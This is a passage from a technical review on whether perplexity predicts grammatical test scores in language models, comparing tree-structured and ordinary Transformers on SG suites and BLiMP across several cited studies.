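The newest large comparison comes from Wang and colleagues, whose bracketed-tree model appeared earlier as an example of SG scoring. They trained 15 Transformers with about 100 million parameters on BBC news. All but four had syntax trees in some form in their training sequences, and the table shows eight of the 15:

| Model | Perplexity | SG score | BLiMP |
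|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 15.4 | 69.8% | 70.8% |
| Trees written as brackets | 14.7 | 81.4% | 81.0% |
| Transformer Grammar | 16.4 | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| Transformer Grammar, nothing hidden | 14.7 | 78.6% | 81.8% |
| Brackets, with half the attention restricted | 14.5 | 78.8% | 82.8% |
| Closing brackets only | 15.1 | 85.4% | 81.0% |
| Brackets in random places | 17.9 | 76.6% | 67.8% |
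| One meaningless token after each word | 14.9 | 75.1% | 70.9% |

Transformer Grammar showed the same pattern as the RNNG. It predicted the news text worse than the ordinary Transformer did but scored 9 points higher on the suites and 12.5 points higher on BLiMP.

The design of Transformer Grammar suggests why lower perplexity need not mean better test scores. Once a phrase such as "the keys to the cabinet" is complete, the model condenses it into a single summary and can access the phrase only through that summary when predicting later words. This prevents "cabinet" from directly influencing the verb, but the model also loses direct access to individual words that are useful for predicting what the rest of an article will mention.

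The "nothing hidden" version in the table tests part of this explanation, since it still builds the summaries but leaves the earlier words visible. Leaving them visible lowered perplexity from 16.4 to 14.7, but reduced the SG score by only 0.6 points and the BLiMP score by 1.5. Hiding the words therefore explains Transformer Grammar's poor perplexity, but most of its advantage on the tests must come from training on trees.

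Extra computation isn't a sufficient explanation either. Brackets make a sequence longer, which gives a Transformer more steps to process each sentence. The model with a meaningless token after each word also had extra steps, and it gained 5 points on SG but almost nothing on BLiMP.

Across all 15 models, those with lower perplexity tended to score higher. The correlation with perplexity is −0.30 for SG score and −0.43 for BLiMP, but with so few models, neither figure is clearly different from zero. Without the two models with the worst perplexity, the correlations shrink to about −0.1 and −0.2. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the differences between models would probably change if they trained them again.

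### When the two grammar scores disagree

Across the same 15 models, SG and BLiMP scores have a correlation of 0.61, which is higher than either has with perplexity but far from perfect. The model with only closing brackets had the best SG score, but several others beat it on BLiMP. Its BLiMP score is provisional because Wang and colleagues had not yet checked it for trees counted twice. The model with randomly placed brackets scored 7 points higher than the ordinary Transformer on SG and 3 points lower on BLiMP.

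The sharpest disagreement is among four older models with 500 million parameters, trained on a version of the BBC text with many repeated articles:

| Model | Perplexity | SG score | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 17.3 | 71.1% | 64.7% |
| Trees written as brackets | 16.0 | 63.1% | 76.1% |
| The same, with doubled closing brackets | 15.9 | 66.0% | 77.7% |
| A variant of Transformer Grammar, nothing hidden | 15.5 | 57.6% | 76.0% |

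The ordinary Transformer has the worst perplexity and BLiMP score of the four models but the best SG score. As measures of syntax, BLiMP and SG therefore support opposite conclusions about whether trees help.

We should expect some disagreement because the collections cover different phenomena and score them differently. Wang and colleagues also average the SG score by group of suites, as *GiLT* does, which changes each suite's weight.

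For tree models, the two scores are calculated differently. On the suites, the model searches for likely trees as it processes each sentence. On BLiMP, a separate parser proposes up to 300 trees for each complete sentence, and the score is the sum of the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentence with each tree. A parser trained on well-formed news sentences may propose worse trees for ungrammatical ones. The sum would then leave out more of the bad sentence's probability than of the good one's, which would help tree models on BLiMP. Wang and colleagues don't test this.

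### Computing perplexity for a tree model

A tree model assigns a probability to a sentence together with a tree. To get the probability of the sentence alone, one would have to add up the probabilities of the sentence with every possible tree, and there are too many. Wang and colleagues again add up only the trees that the parser proposes:

P(sentence) ≥ Σ P(sentence, tree), over at most 300 trees

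The sum leaves out some of the probability, so the true total can only be higher. The calculation also uses only the most probable tree of each earlier sentence as context for the next. It then divides the total surprisal by the number of ordinary tokens, excluding brackets, so the result is comparable with an ordinary Transformer's.

The calculation therefore tends to make tree models look worse at prediction than they are, but this bias is probably too small to explain Transformer Grammar's poor perplexity. Transformer Grammar's surprisal is 0.094 bits per token higher than the ordinary Transformer's, or 2.35 bits over a 25-token sentence. To account for that gap, the trees missing from the calculation would have to hold about four-fifths of the sentence's probability. The "nothing hidden" version was scored the same way and had lower perplexity than the ordinary Transformer, so a general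 fault in the method is an unlikely explanation.

### The gap in larger models

Wang and colleagues also trained models with 500 million and 1 billion parameters. This table shows how many points the tree models scored above the ordinary Transformer of the same size:

| Comparison | 100 million | 500 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees as brackets, SG | +11.6 | +2.6 | +1.9 |
| Trees as brackets, BLiMP | +10.2 | +10.5 | +2.1 |
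| Transformer Grammar, SG | +9.4 | −1.3 | Not tested |
| Transformer Grammar, BLiMP | +12.5 | +11.0 | Not tested |

At 500 million parameters, Transformer Grammar still had worse perplexity than the ordinary model (15.5 against 14.0) and a much better BLiMP score, but it no longer did better on the suites. At 1 billion, it led by only about 2 points on both BLiMP and the suites, and on the suites a lead that small could be due to the choice of items. Wang and colleagues give no perplexities for the largest models, so it is unclear whether Transformer Grammar still combines worse perplexity with better scores at that size.

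The table doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the training text changed too. The 100-million-parameter models were trained on BBC articles with many repeats, the 500-million-parameter models in this table on BBC articles without repeats, and the largest models on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Either the larger networks or the larger and more varied text could explain why the ordinary Transformer caught up.

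Structure doesn't always help small models either. In *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025) tested three architectures that have to discover sentence structure without example trees. Each had about 15 million parameters and was trained on 100 million tokens of English. An ordinary Transformer scored 76.3% on BLiMP, compared with 69.8% to 73.5% for the others. It also had the best perplexity (or pseudo-perplexity, an equivalent measure used for models that fill in missing words), so in this study choosing by perplexity would also have selected the model with the best BLiMP score.

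### Where perplexity and grammar improve together

Very weak models do badly on both measures. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the 5-gram model had by far the worst perplexity on the two larger samples, and it never scored appreciably above chance on the suites. Yet training it on more text cut its perplexity from 240 to 106 without improving its syntax, because its window was still too short for most of the suites.

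Within one neural architecture, more training text usually improves both perplexity and test scores. GPT-2 had the lowest SG scores of the neural models when trained on the two smaller samples and the highest when trained on the two larger ones, while its perplexity fell from 530 to 32. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) found that 134 published BLiMP averages rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of training data. *BLiMP-RO* reports the same pattern for small Romanian models, even when the number of training steps was held constant.

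Damage to a model can also worsen both its perplexity and its test scores. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) replaced LayerNorm, a standard component that keeps the numbers inside a Transformer within a stable range. This made the models worse at predicting Wikipedia text and lowered their accuracy on three BLiMP phenomena by 0.6 to 6 points, with smaller drops in larger models.

Such results would produce a strong correlation between perplexity and test scores in any collection of models that differ widely in training data. The data of Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, are well suited to testing whether perplexity is still informative among similar models. Kunz trained 25 English models with the same architecture, tokeniser and size (125 million parameters). One was trained on text originally written in English, and the others on text that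 Gemma 3 had translated into English from 24 different languages.

Nineteen of those languages had enough text for a full gigabyte of translation. Among the 19 models trained on these translations, the correlation between perplexity on English web text and BLiMP accuracy is only −0.33. For example, the model trained on translations from Maltese had a better perplexity than the one trained on translations from Tamil (21.3 versus 25.2) but a lower BLiMP score (71.8% versus 73.5%). Adding the five models that had less text changes the correlation to −0.90, but this depends heavily on the models for Upper Sorbian and Northern Sámi, which had very little text and did badly on both measures.

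Kunz also found that perplexity and BLiMP accuracy correlated with different properties of the training text. The better Gemma translated from a language, the lower the resulting model's perplexity (a correlation of −0.82 on web text), but translation quality didn't predict BLiMP accuracy. The best predictor of BLiMP accuracy was how similar the source language's syntax is to English syntax (a correlation of 0.61). Plausibly, good translations teach a model which English words go together, while translations from a language with similar syntax preserve more of the sentence patterns that BLiMP tests.

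Models with different architectures can differ in perplexity but not in test scores, even when they are trained on the same text. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) reported in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize* that Transformers had lower perplexity than comparable LSTMs, but the two did equally well on tests of constructions that they had filtered out of the training text.

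The way a test is scored may matter too. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) correlated perplexity with accuracy on six general benchmarks. The correlation was 0.77 on a test scored by adding up the probabilities of whole continuations and 0.20 on one scored on a single token. BLiMP's whole-sentence scores resemble the first kind and the regions scored in the SG suites are closer to the second, so perplexity should predict BLiMP scores better than SG scores. It does in Wang and colleagues' data, but the difference is too small to confirm this, and the six benchmarks also differ in many ways besides scoring.

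### When perplexity can stand in for a suite

Perplexity is a reasonable substitute for test scores when the models share an architecture and a tokeniser, were trained on the same kind of text, and differ greatly in perplexity. It can show that a model was trained on too little text or that a training run went wrong, and such a model will probably do badly on grammar as well. Developers compute perplexity during training anyway, so this check requires no extra computation.

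Perplexity is a less useful guide to grammar scores late in training. *Logic Before Language* (2026) compared four ways of training a model on about 109 billion tokens. All four reached about 80% on BLiMP early on, while perplexity kept falling for much longer. The final perplexities ranged only from 11.07 to 11.18. Neither measure is much help in distinguishing the models at that stage, and a further drop in perplexity is weak evidence of better grammar.

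Models with different tokenisers are even harder to compare, because their perplexities are not on the same scale. Güven and colleagues found that Llama and Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters did about as well on polarity items in 33 languages as tiny single-language models trained on 100 megabytes of text. Perplexity per token couldn't have predicted this result, and model size would have wrongly predicted that the larger models would do better.

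A model can be good at predicting one kind of text and lack the grammar of another. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* includes a test of "wanna", which is fine in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "\*Who do you wanna laugh?". The original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of mostly written web text, scored 43.6%. The same architecture trained on 100 million words of speech and simple writing scored 92.1%, although it did worse than GPT-2 on the other three phenomena in the study.

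Accuracy on any single construction has to be measured with the suite itself. In the same study, Transformers were trained on increasing amounts of child-oriented text, and their average accuracy rose from 60.3% at 10 million words to 74.7% at 100 million. But on questions such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?", paired with "\*Did the man who read the book will leave?", their accuracy fell from 55.0% to 51.9%.
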